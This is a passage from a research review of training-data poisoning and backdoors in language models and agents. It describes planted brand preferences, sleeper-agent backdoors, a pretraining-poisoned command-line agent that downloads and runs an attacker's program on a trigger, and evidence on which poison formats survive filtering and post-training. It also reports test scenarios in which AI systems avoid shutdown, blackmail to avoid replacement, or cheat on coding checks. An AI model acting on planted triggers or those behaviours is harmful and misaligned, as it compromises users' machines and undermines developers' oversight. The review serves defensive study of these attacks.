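The researchers also considered advertisements, because anyone can buy space on many websites at once through automated exchanges. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A page usually contains only an instruction for the visitor's browser to fetch an advertisement, and Common Crawl saves the page without running that instruction.

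Some crawlers do run such instructions, so the researchers revisited 10,000 pages with an automated browser. Most advertising slots now filled, but in 76% of them the advertisement sat in a separate frame, whose contents the browser keeps apart from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% contained text in the page itself, none of it written by advertisers. About two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions that Google displays when no advertisement fills the slot, and the rest was stray program code.

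Browsers and advertising networks use these frames for reasons unrelated to AI training, so the protection is accidental. It covers only advertisements that an outside network supplies. The researchers left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a website's owner approves, which can appear as ordinary text in the page. These would be hard to place in large numbers because an attacker would have to arrange them with each owner.

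### Rewriting the dataset with a model

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects four kinds of poison that Zhang and colleagues had used. Three kinds consist of a trigger followed by gibberish, a repetition of the user's instructions, or a harmful answer. The fourth consists of claims that one thing is better than another. Graf and colleagues placed each kind in at least 250 pages that had passed the quality filters. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then rewrote the pages paragraph by paragraph in an encyclopedic style.

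| Kind of poison | Pages tested | What had to survive | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | The trigger and the garbled text | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | 310 | The word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one thing is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |

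Rewriting almost eliminated the gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived, because a faithful rewrite keeps fluent opinions. The content of the harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but the exact wording of the trigger rarely did. Rewriting would therefore stop most of the poisoned pages from creating the backdoor, but it would leave much of the harmful text in the dataset.

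Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that planted claims would probably pass most filters because they are ordinary English, and that a filter for improbable text might catch gibberish. They did not test this, but the rewriting results support them, at least for this procedure. Graf and colleagues counted the poison that survived rewriting but did not measure its effect on a model trained on the rewritten pages, so the 65.3% of claims that survived could produce more or less than 65.3% of the original effect.

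### Training models on planted preferences

Because claims survived filtering best, the researchers used them in their training experiment. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing claims that promoted one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the training tokens. The researchers wrote the claims in three text formats: an exchange between a labelled user and assistant, a labelled question and answer, and the same content without labels.

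The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to two prepared answers, one favouring the promoted company and one favouring its rival. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the answer favouring the promoted company was more probable. Zhang and colleagues had used a similar measure. Graf and colleagues scored each model after pretraining and again after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example instructions and answers. The tuning data was clean, and a clean control model of each size went through the same stages.

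The table shows results for the user-and-assistant format, averaged over the three pairs of companies. Each pair of figures gives the result before tuning, then after. The poison columns show how many percentage points the poisoned model scored above the clean control. The last column is the effect after tuning divided by the effect before it, at the highest poison rate.

| Parameters | Score of clean control | Effect of 0.001% poison | Effect of 0.01% poison | Effect of 0.1% poison | Share of effect left (0.1% poison) |
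|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% → 56.5% | +3.0 → +1.8 | +9.5 → +5.5 | +18.6 → +7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 53.2% → 55.1% | +4.7 → +3.1 | +16.0 → +5.3 | +20.1 → +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 53.3% → 54.8% | +6.5 → +4.2 | +15.1 → +2.9 | +19.6 → +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 52.1% → 53.5% | +11.1 → +1.5 | +17.6 → +2.7 | +20.7 → +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% → 51.3% | +11.2 → +2.3 | +18.7 → +3.3 | +19.0 → +2.6 | 14% |

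Before tuning, the poison worked in all five models. At the highest poisoning rate, its effect was close to 20 points in each. At the lowest rate, the effect grew with model size, from 3 points in the smallest model to about 11 in the two largest. More poison had diminishing returns. In the largest model, a hundred times as much poison less than doubled the effect.

Clean instruction tuning then removed most of the poison's effect, especially in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, about 40% of the effect remained in the 65-million-parameter model, and under 15% in models with 709 million parameters or more. The decline with size was less regular at the two lower rates, where the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about a fifth of the effect.

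After tuning, the effect in the two largest models also did not change consistently with the amount of poison. In the largest model, it was 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points as the poisoning rate rose a hundredfold. A real remaining preference would normally grow with the amount of poison. Differences this small could be partly or wholly due to chance.

Before tuning, the format of the poison made little difference: at the highest rate, all three formats moved the score by 17 to 21 points at every model size. After tuning, the largest model kept an effect of 2.6 points from the user-and-assistant format and 2.2 from labelled questions and answers. With unlabelled text, its score was 0.3 points below the clean control. Graf and colleagues say that the user-and-assistant format would be easy to filter out. The unlabelled format looks most like a real comment, so it is the best suited to get past a filter.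 Clean training removed its effect most completely in the three larger models, but in the two smallest it kept a larger effect than either labelled format.

Part of the drop after tuning may come from a change in the test format. The researchers questioned each pretrained model in the same format as its poison, but used a standard chat format for the tuned models. A model that had learned to associate the claim with a particular format could score lower in a different one, even if tuning had not removed the claim.

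Zhang and colleagues did not find this decline with model size in an earlier experiment. They planted preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters, at a poison rate of 0.1%, and the preferences persisted through two stages of post-training with no clear pattern by size. One of their backdoors, which made a model repeat its instructions, worked better in larger models. The largest model that Graf and colleagues trained is tiny by current standards, so extending their trend to commercial models would be a guess.

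### Whether a preference between companies is a value

The experiment shows that planted claims can change which of two answers a model rates as more probable, but this is weak evidence about the model's values. At the highest poison rate, the largest model still favoured the rival in more than a quarter of comparisons before tuning. The score also does not measure what the model would write if a customer asked for advice. Training on enough text that places a company's name beside words of praise could produce such a shift without giving the model an aim of helping that company.

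The planted preference needed no trigger, so in that respect it was more like a value than the gibberish backdoor was. But in the larger models it mostly disappeared during later training, and the test questions were about the same companies as the poison. The scores don't measure whether a model that had come to favour Boeing's interests would also play down the company's accidents when summarising the news, or recommend its shares.

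Even a strong and lasting preference could be a mistaken belief. A model trained on many claims that Boeing's aircraft are more reliable might recommend them to help the user. One test would be to give the model convincing evidence that a rival's product suits the user better. A model that only held a false belief should change its recommendation, whereas one that favoured Boeing would tend to find reasons to keep it.

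## Backdoors that survive clean post-training

In the web-comment experiment, clean instruction tuning removed most of the planted brand preferences from the larger models, so it partly substituted for a filter. It may be less effective against a backdoor, because clean data rarely contains the trigger.

### Early tests of safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the date and exploitable code when it gave the next. They then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless ones, and adversarial training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of these reliably removed the backdoor. With the trigger, the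 code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise the trigger more exactly, so prompts that merely resembled it became less likely to expose the backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. They question whether a real attacker would have access at that point. The experiment simulated a poisoning attack that had already succeeded, and did not test whether text on the web could plant such a backdoor.

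Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. After clean post-training, three of their four kinds of poison still had a measurable effect, and the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100% of prompts. It was about as strong at a poison rate of 0.01%, and it still survived at 0.001%.

The fourth kind, meant to make the model answer harmful requests after a trigger, failed. The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, which seems to contradict Hubinger's result, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which received only about 5% of a full training run, may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. The post-training data also contained safe answers to harmful requests, the kind of direct counter-training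 that Souly and colleagues found to work quickly. Neither 2024 study showed that pretraining poison alone could plant a complex harmful behavior that survives post-training.

### Planting a command during pretraining

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, from October 2026, studies this question in command-line agents, which operate a computer by typing commands. The researchers used the open Qwen3 design to pretrain models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. The main poison rate was 0.1%, or about 100 million tokens. This equals roughly half a million short documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document experiment.

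The planted behaviour was to produce a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace the program at any time, so one memorised command gives lasting control over the victim's machine.

The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. The other was a type of file path that users at a targeted organisation might include in their own requests. The tests used paths that were absent from the poisoned data, but paths taken from that data gave nearly the same result, so the models had learnt to respond to a type of path and not only to particular examples.

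Three clean post-training stages turned each model into an agent. Fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples taught it to converse and to answer requests with commands. Preference training then trained it to prefer the safer answer in each of 9,369 pairs. Finally, reinforcement learning on 200 tasks rewarded commands that did what the task required.

The table shows results for the more effective of two poison designs, averaged over three training runs. The first figure in each cell is the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. The figure in brackets is the share of individual attempts that succeeded.

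| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
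| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% (0.0%) | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

The scores after pretraining are low because the models had not yet learnt the chat format that the test used. Fine-tuning taught them the format, which made the backdoor visible. The two later stages changed little. They removed about 20% of the rare trigger's effect in the largest model (the score fell from 13.1 to 10.5) and none of the ordinary trigger's effect.

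Even the 20% is uncertain, because training runs that differed only in random seed gave very different results. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the final score ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

### What 32 attempts do to the figures

The researchers count at least one success in 32 attempts because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs it to work only once. This is a reasonable measure of risk, but it makes a weak backdoor look much stronger. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is:

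1 − (1 − *p*)^32

A 2% chance per attempt becomes a 48% chance over 32 attempts.

The measured rates rise less steeply than this formula predicts. In one of the runs with the largest model and the rare trigger, 4.0% of single attempts succeeded. The formula gives 73% for 32 attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The successes all came from a fifth of the prompts, on which the agent issued the command in about one attempt in five. An attacker would therefore gain more from reaching many different requests than from repeating the same one.

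The comparison between triggers also depends on the measure. In the largest model, the ordinary trigger's final score is about nine times the rare trigger's over 32 attempts (92.7% against 10.5%), but about 28 times over single attempts (50.9% against 1.8%). The single-attempt figures are the right comparison for attack success rates from studies that tried each prompt once.

### Clean controls and capability scores

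The researchers also trained one model of each size without poison. These clean controls never issued the malicious command, with or without a trigger, so poisoning accounts for all the successes.

After post-training, the poisoned models did not issue the command in response to any of 300 ordinary requests. When the researchers removed the rare trigger string from its test prompts or replaced it with a harmless identifier, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. They report no matching control for the ordinary trigger, such as similar file paths from other organisations, so it is less clear how specific that trigger is.

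The poison barely changed the models' measured abilities, so a developer who checked only their test scores would see no sign of the backdoor. On five standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. After all the training, the poisoned models chose the right program for 67.2% of command-line requests, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They reproduced the full reference command for 11.5% of requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model.

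### Showing a behaviour or stating a rule

The researchers compared two kinds of poisoned documents. The first kind demonstrates the behaviour through simulated conversations, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The second kind states the rule in ordinary technical prose, presenting the link between trigger and command as established practice. Both kinds covered many subjects and styles.

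Stated rules worked far better than demonstrations. In the largest model, after all three post-training stages, stated rules with the ordinary trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts over 32 attempts, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. With the rare trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%. This makes filtering harder, because the stated rules appear in technical prose, which lacks the recognisable format of imitation conversations.

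The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a response pattern, while statements teach something closer to a belief. Clean post-training consists largely of conversations, so it can overwrite a response pattern learnt from other conversations. It contains nothing about the false rule, so it does not correct it. The agent learns how to use commands and can then apply the rule in a chat format that was absent from the poisoned data. This would help an attacker, who usually cannot know the final format.

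This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers also used 50 writing styles for the stated rules and only 20 for the demonstrations, so greater variety could account for part of the difference.

Other work gives the explanation some support. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that training on artificial documents often, but not always, gives a model genuine beliefs. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Training on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could make a model do it more or less often.

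Meinke and Evans (2023) found a much weaker effect in an earlier experiment, *Tell, don't show*. They trained a chat model on examples in which it refused to give medical advice, along with statements that it should advise on certain parts of the body. The statements multiplied the odds of an answer on those parts by only about 1.8. In a separate task, the influence of such statements grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters. The planted rule in the command-line experiment may have had much more influence because nothing in the clean data contradicted it, whereas Meinke and Evans's statements competed with demonstrations of the opposite behaviour.

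### Fewer documents and no filtered run

The researchers also tested two lower poison rates on the largest model, using stated rules and the rare trigger. They trained one model at each rate and compared both with one of the main runs.

| Poison rate | Poisoned documents | Final success over 32 attempts | Final success in single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
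| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Cutting the amount of poison to a tenth removed nearly all of the effect, but a small effect remained even with 2,500 documents. The researchers attribute the slightly higher score at the lowest rate to chance. With about 1,000 test prompts, scores of 0.8% and 1.4% correspond to roughly 8 and 14 prompts. The same tasks scored 0% without the trigger. With 250 documents, the backdoor failed at every model size.

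In another single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, including 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8% over 32 attempts. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens reached only 0.8%. The smaller model also scored higher than all three models of its size in the main experiment, which were trained on ten times as many poisoned documents. There are too few runs to tell whether extra clean text weakens this backdoor, unlike the gibberish one, or whether chance differences between runs are very large.

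The lower-rate runs also provide little evidence about the stronger trigger. Outside the main experiment, the researchers tested the ordinary trigger with at most 2,500 documents, and only in the two smaller models. It is therefore unknown how far the 92.7% would fall if a filter removed, say, nine tenths of the poison.

The researchers discuss filtering but did not test it. They mixed the poison into FineWeb, a web dataset that its developers had already filtered, so none of the poisoned documents had to pass a quality filter. The study therefore supplies the unfiltered run and the clean control of a two-stage test, but no filtered run. As a defence, the researchers trust checking an agent's commands before they run more than filtering, because they say it works whatever the trigger is.

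### Backdoors planted in a finished model

The pretraining experiment can't measure how much clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, because the models couldn't use the test format before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might have weakened the backdoor while also teaching the models the format needed to detect it. An experiment that starts from a working chat model avoids this problem.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, fine-tuned programming agents to send out secret credentials when they saw a trigger. At first this worked on all 100 test prompts. After clean fine-tuning on programming tasks, the attack success rate was 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. Each model attempted each prompt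 once, so one percentage point is one prompt.

Clean fine-tuning removed 80% to 93% of this backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. The second result agrees with the pretraining experiment. Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because it rewards or penalises only what the agent does during training. Without the trigger, the agent doesn't issue the malicious command, so training never penalises it.

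A developer can also train against backdoors without knowing what they are. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in an already poisoned agent and then trained the agent to ignore the known trigger, hoping this would also remove the unknown backdoor. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and the training that followed removed nearly all the rest. One agent behaved normally again but still had traces of the original trigger in its internal activity. Because this defence deliberately targets backdoors, its success is only weak evidence about whether they survive ordinary clean post-training.

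### Why model size had opposite effects

In the command-line experiment, the backdoor became stronger as models grew. The brand preferences in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* faded more in larger models. The command-line researchers suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. That would not explain the opposite trend in the brand preferences, but the two studies differ in several ways that could.

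The brand study compares the effect after tuning with the effect before it, but the command-line study can report only the final success rate because its starting scores are unusable. Its larger models may have learnt the backdoor better during pretraining and then lost as large a share of it in tuning as the smaller models did.

The difficulty of the task may also matter. An agent needs some skill to produce an exact command in an unfamiliar format, whereas the brand test only measures which of two prepared answers a model gives a higher probability. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. Their prompt-repeating backdoor worked better in larger models, but the gibberish backdoor, which takes no skill, showed no clear pattern with size.

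The trigger could explain both trends, though neither study tested this. Tuning on ordinary conversations can change how a model compares products on any prompt, but it has little effect on the model's response to a trigger that isn't in the data. If larger models learn more from the same clean examples, they would lose more of an untriggered preference and still keep a triggered behaviour.

Differences in the amount of poison do not explain why the preferences faded. In the brand study, the datasets grew with the models, so the larger models trained on more poison and still kept less of its effect. In the command-line study, every model trained on the same amount of text, which was about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, so the comparison does not separate the effect of model size from that of training text per parameter.

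In the larger models in the brand study, unlabelled prose had the weakest effect after tuning, which is some evidence against the idea that stated claims last longest. But that prose consisted of 40 short questions and answers, each repeated roughly 20,000 times in the largest model's training data, whereas the command-line poison came from half a million varied documents. Variety may help a model learn a claim instead of a particular wording. Meinke and Evans wrote 200 versions of each statement because earlier work had found that rephrasing helps.

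The two studies also barely overlap in model size, since the largest model in the brand study had 1.3 billion parameters and the smallest in the command-line study had 0.6 billion. A direct comparison would require planting a triggered rule and an untriggered preference in the same models, using equally varied documents, and scoring both the same way before and after tuning. Until someone does this, there is little basis for predicting how either kind of poison would affect a frontier model. The command-line researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they studied, but acknowledge that they could not test this.

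### A false rule and a changed value

Persistence is the only one of the three signs of a changed value that the planted command clearly shows. The command needs a trigger, and although it appears in response to many new requests, it is always the same. If the researchers are right that the models acquired a belief, an agent that runs the command may be acting on a false technical belief, without any disposition to favour the attacker.

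The researchers say they have not shown that poisoned pretraining data can plant more flexible behaviour as durably, such as inserting a different vulnerability into each program an agent edits. Hubinger's models wrote vulnerable code, but they learnt to do so through direct fine-tuning. A hidden goal of advancing someone's interests would require even more flexibility, because the model would have to work out what serves that person in situations the poisoned data did not cover.

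## Adding and removing text about misbehaving AI

The backdoored command-line agents had learnt a false rule about software. Pretraining text also contains claims about AI systems, which a model may apply to itself once its developers tell it that it is an AI assistant. Many stories and essays on the web describe AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and training on them might make a model more likely to do the same. This possibility is called self-fulfilling misalignment. (A model is misaligned to the extent that it acts on aims its developers would reject.) It could happen without an attacker, since people wrote most of this text for other reasons, but an attacker could add more.

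Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from scratch on data with different content about AI. They wanted to change what they call the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when asked to act as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. Their experiment comes closer to testing value formation than the backdoor and brand experiments do, because it concerns whose interests an AI system favours and the effect needs no trigger.

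### Four versions of the training data

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. A further 50 billion tokens of longer and better-selected documents followed, in a stage called midtraining. This stage included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, so that the models would know the format of the later test. The four main models differed as follows:

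- The unfiltered model trained on ordinary data, with whatever the web contains about AI. Its pretraining run came from *Deep Ignorance*.
- The filtered model trained on data from which the researchers had removed most text about AI.
- A third model trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave.
- A fourth trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well.

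The filter was a blocklist that the researchers wrote by hand. Some terms, such as the names of AI companies and famous fictional robots, were enough on their own to remove a document. The filter also removed any document that contained both a word for an intelligent machine and a word for harm or danger, anywhere in the text. They aimed to catch all 230 documents in a labelled sample that showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than 10% of the training data.

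The finished blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. To keep the dataset the same size, the researchers replaced the flagged documents with copies of randomly chosen unflagged documents. They did not include a run with documents removed at random.

The filter also removed neutral news about AI, technical papers and favourable portrayals. The filtered model was therefore trained on very little text about AI of any kind, so its results don't show how much of the effect came from removing hostile portrayals and how much from removing text about AI in general.

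The researchers based the synthetic documents on 2,671 questions they would later use in the test. For each question, other language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI system faces a similar situation, chooses one of the two actions, and has reasons for avoiding the other. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. Each of the two models with added documents trained on about 7.4 million of them, roughly 30,000 times the number used to plant the gibberish backdoor. They made up about 1% of each model's training tokens.

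### How the researchers measured misalignment

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions based on published texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and two possible actions. The misaligned action always has some practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, the model is designing its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or make the successor loyal to the model's own goals while appearing to follow the developers.

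A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the misaligned action, so a model that chose at random would score 50%. The researchers asked every question in eight versions, combining four layouts with both orders of the two answers.

The 2,671 questions with matching synthetic documents came from articles, essays and podcasts. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and have no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends to new situations, although they share the format and general subject of the first group.

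### Scores before and after post-training

The researchers also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only late in training. They added the documents to some versions during midtraining, and to others after midtraining, in an extra billion tokens of which half were synthetic. Both kinds were trained on about a tenth as much synthetic text as the models that had it throughout training.

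All the figures below are rates of misaligned answers. The last two columns use the article questions. For the final column, the researchers also told the model in a standing instruction that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Pretrained, article questions | Pretrained, textbook questions | After post-training | After post-training, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
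| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned AI added at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
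| Aligned AI added at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Text about AI removed, aligned AI added throughout | 4.2% | 4.0% | 15.6% | 7.3% |

Before post-training, filtering cut misaligned answers by about a third on the article questions and by nearly half on the textbook questions. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced them much more, even though the model was still trained on all the hostile text that the filter would have removed.

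Documents about misbehaving AI had a small effect when they were spread throughout training. They raised the score by six points on the article questions, to about what random choice would give, and by less than one point on the textbook questions. The effect was clearer in the late versions, which scored well above 50% on both sets of questions after training on far fewer synthetic documents. An attacker who can reach the last part of pretraining may therefore need much less text than one who contributes to the whole dataset. However, the documents were also more concentrated in the version that added them at the end, so timing may not explain all of the difference.

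These results contain parts of two different two-stage tests. For the web's own text about AI, there are unfiltered and filtered runs, but the only data without such text came from the filter, so the filtered run also has to serve as the clean control. For the planted documents, the unfiltered model is a clean control, but the researchers never ran the filter on data containing them, so we can't calculate what share of the documents' effect a filter would remove.

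For post-training, the researchers fine-tuned every model on 2.15 million conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned documents throughout, from 35 points to between 22 and 29, depending on the standing instruction. It also reduced the filter's advantage from 14 points to between 4 and 10.

Post-training also made the models trained on aligned documents worse, some slightly and others considerably. The one that received them latest in training went from 0.9% to 15.2%. Tice and colleagues suggest this happened because the two sets of data covered different subjects. Their documents were about deception and seeking power, while the safety examples in the post-training data were mostly about toxic language and dangerous requests from users.

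The model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered one, at 26.9% against 34.9%. This is the opposite of what self-fulfilling misalignment predicts. One possible explanation, based on earlier work on toxic text, is that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clearer internal representation of it. But this explanation is incomplete at best, because the models given the same kind of documents late in training stayed worse than the unfiltered model after identical post-training. The first model's score had also fallen early in midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents at the same rate as before, and the researchers found no explanation for that either.

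### Harmless fine-tuning afterwards

Earlier research had suggested that further fine-tuning of a finished model, even on harmless data, can bring back tendencies from pretraining. If so, the models might have a worse disposition than their low scores after post-training indicated. Tice and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their post-trained models on another 1.86 million conversations, about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming.

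During ordinary further training, the models generally kept the scores they had at the end of post-training, whatever their pretraining data. An early draft reported that some models drifted back towards their pretraining scores, but the researchers dropped this finding after a test with far more data failed to reproduce it. The current result is evidence that the differences between models are stable under such training, and evidence against the idea that post-training merely covered up the models' earlier tendencies.

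The four main models were stable under harmless training, but all of them, including the one with aligned documents, became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on narrow sets of bad advice.

### What a multiple-choice answer can show

Tice and colleagues accept the objection that a model that selects the honest option in a questionnaire may still act dishonestly when it has a task to complete. They reply that 6.9-billion-parameter models cannot carry out the long tasks needed for a more realistic test, and that they chose to use their computing budget to test many kinds of training data rather than one or two stronger models. They describe the scores as measures of propensity, meaning what a model tends to choose rather than what it is able to do.

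Two checks supported using the questions as a measure of misalignment. GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to pick what a misaligned AI would choose. Models that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice also chose the misaligned action much more often.

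GPT-5.2 produced almost opposite scores under two instructions, which also suggests that a score partly reflects which character the model is imitating. Such a score fits the researchers' definition of an alignment prior, but it is weaker evidence about which goals a model would pursue in its own work.

A more serious problem is that the documents closely resemble the test questions. Every synthetic document was based on a test question, and for each question about 2,800 documents described how an AI system had answered it. The aligned documents had just as large an effect on answers to the textbook questions, which weakens this objection. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same style, with the same kind of choice between a tempting action and a proper one.

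The researchers' experiments with fiction also suggest that training documents work better when they resemble the test. They midtrained models on about 880 million tokens of classic stories rewritten to include kind AI companions, and on new stories about a virtuous character. Both worked much less well than the documents based on test questions. The researchers say that the stories' lower similarity to the test may be the main reason, though the stories also had many more words about plot and scenery.

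A separate personality questionnaire also suggests a narrow effect. Before post-training, training on aligned documents lowered scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed the five broad traits that psychologists commonly measure, such as agreeableness. Post-training removed most of the differences in the negative traits.

A bias towards one answer position could also distort the scores, because a model that always picked the first option would score 50% across the two orders. The unfiltered model had the largest such bias, but the bias is unlikely to explain the filter's whole effect. If the filtered model had no bias, the unfiltered model would have needed to choose the same position about 86% of the time for this bias alone to produce a 14-point gap, and on most prompts the figure was between 40% and 60%.

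Chance differences between training runs are harder to exclude. The researchers trained each version once, and a full run cost about $35,000. Their error margins, typically one or two points, measure only how much scores varied when the same questions were laid out differently. A 35-point gap is too large to dismiss as chance, but chance could account for some or all of the six-point rise from misaligned documents spread throughout training.

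The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, the open model family whose post-training data the researchers reused, scored 15.2% with no standing instruction, close to the 13.2% of the model with aligned documents throughout. This suggests that a developer can reach a similar score by other means. It doesn't show that the documents were useless, because Olmo 3 had trained on about ten times as much text and had gone through additional post-training.

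### OpenAI's follow-up on a larger model

A better test of conduct requires a more capable model. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported preliminary experiments on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy of the pretrained model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, about 340 million tokens. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and a third copy received neither set.

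All three copies then went through post-training for reasoning, which rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and similar tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide or amplify the documents' effect. The three models did equally well on tests of science and programming.

As expected, the model trained on aligned documents did best on the original study's multiple-choice questions, the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, and the one trained on neither came in between. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models chose aligned answers much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

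The order mostly disappeared in seven tests of chat behaviour, which included obedience to OpenAI's published rules for its models, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use, and willingness to blackmail someone to avoid replacement. Aligned and misaligned documents led to similar scores on five of the seven. Aligned documents gave the better result on blackmail, while misaligned documents did so on a test of concern for human well-being.

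The tests closest to real conduct gave the models tools and a task. One set checked for covert rule-breaking, and another used impossible programming problems, so a model could pass the checks only by cheating. The model trained on aligned documents did best on some of these tests and worst on another, and the three models' averages did not differ significantly.

The two studies agree on the questionnaire results but not on how much can be concluded from them. Several differences might explain why the effect did not spread. OpenAI used a larger model, applied reasoning-focused post-training, which the original study lacked, and added the documents only after ordinary pretraining. It acknowledges that 340 million tokens may have been too few and that the effect might last better if the documents were added earlier. But the original study found that late insertion had the larger effect on pretrained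 models, and its model trained with the documents at the end kept much of its advantage after post-training. Timing alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

On the chat tests, the model was at least as well aligned after training on either kind of document as it was without them. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind may make alignment more salient to the model, so that it later learns good behaviour more efficiently. This would fit the odd result in the original study, where the model trained on text about misbehaving AI throughout pretraining ended up giving misaligned answers less often than the unfiltered model. Alternatively, the documents may teach models to recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI did not control for this, nor did it train a copy on unrelated documents, which would have shown whether extra text of any kind helps.

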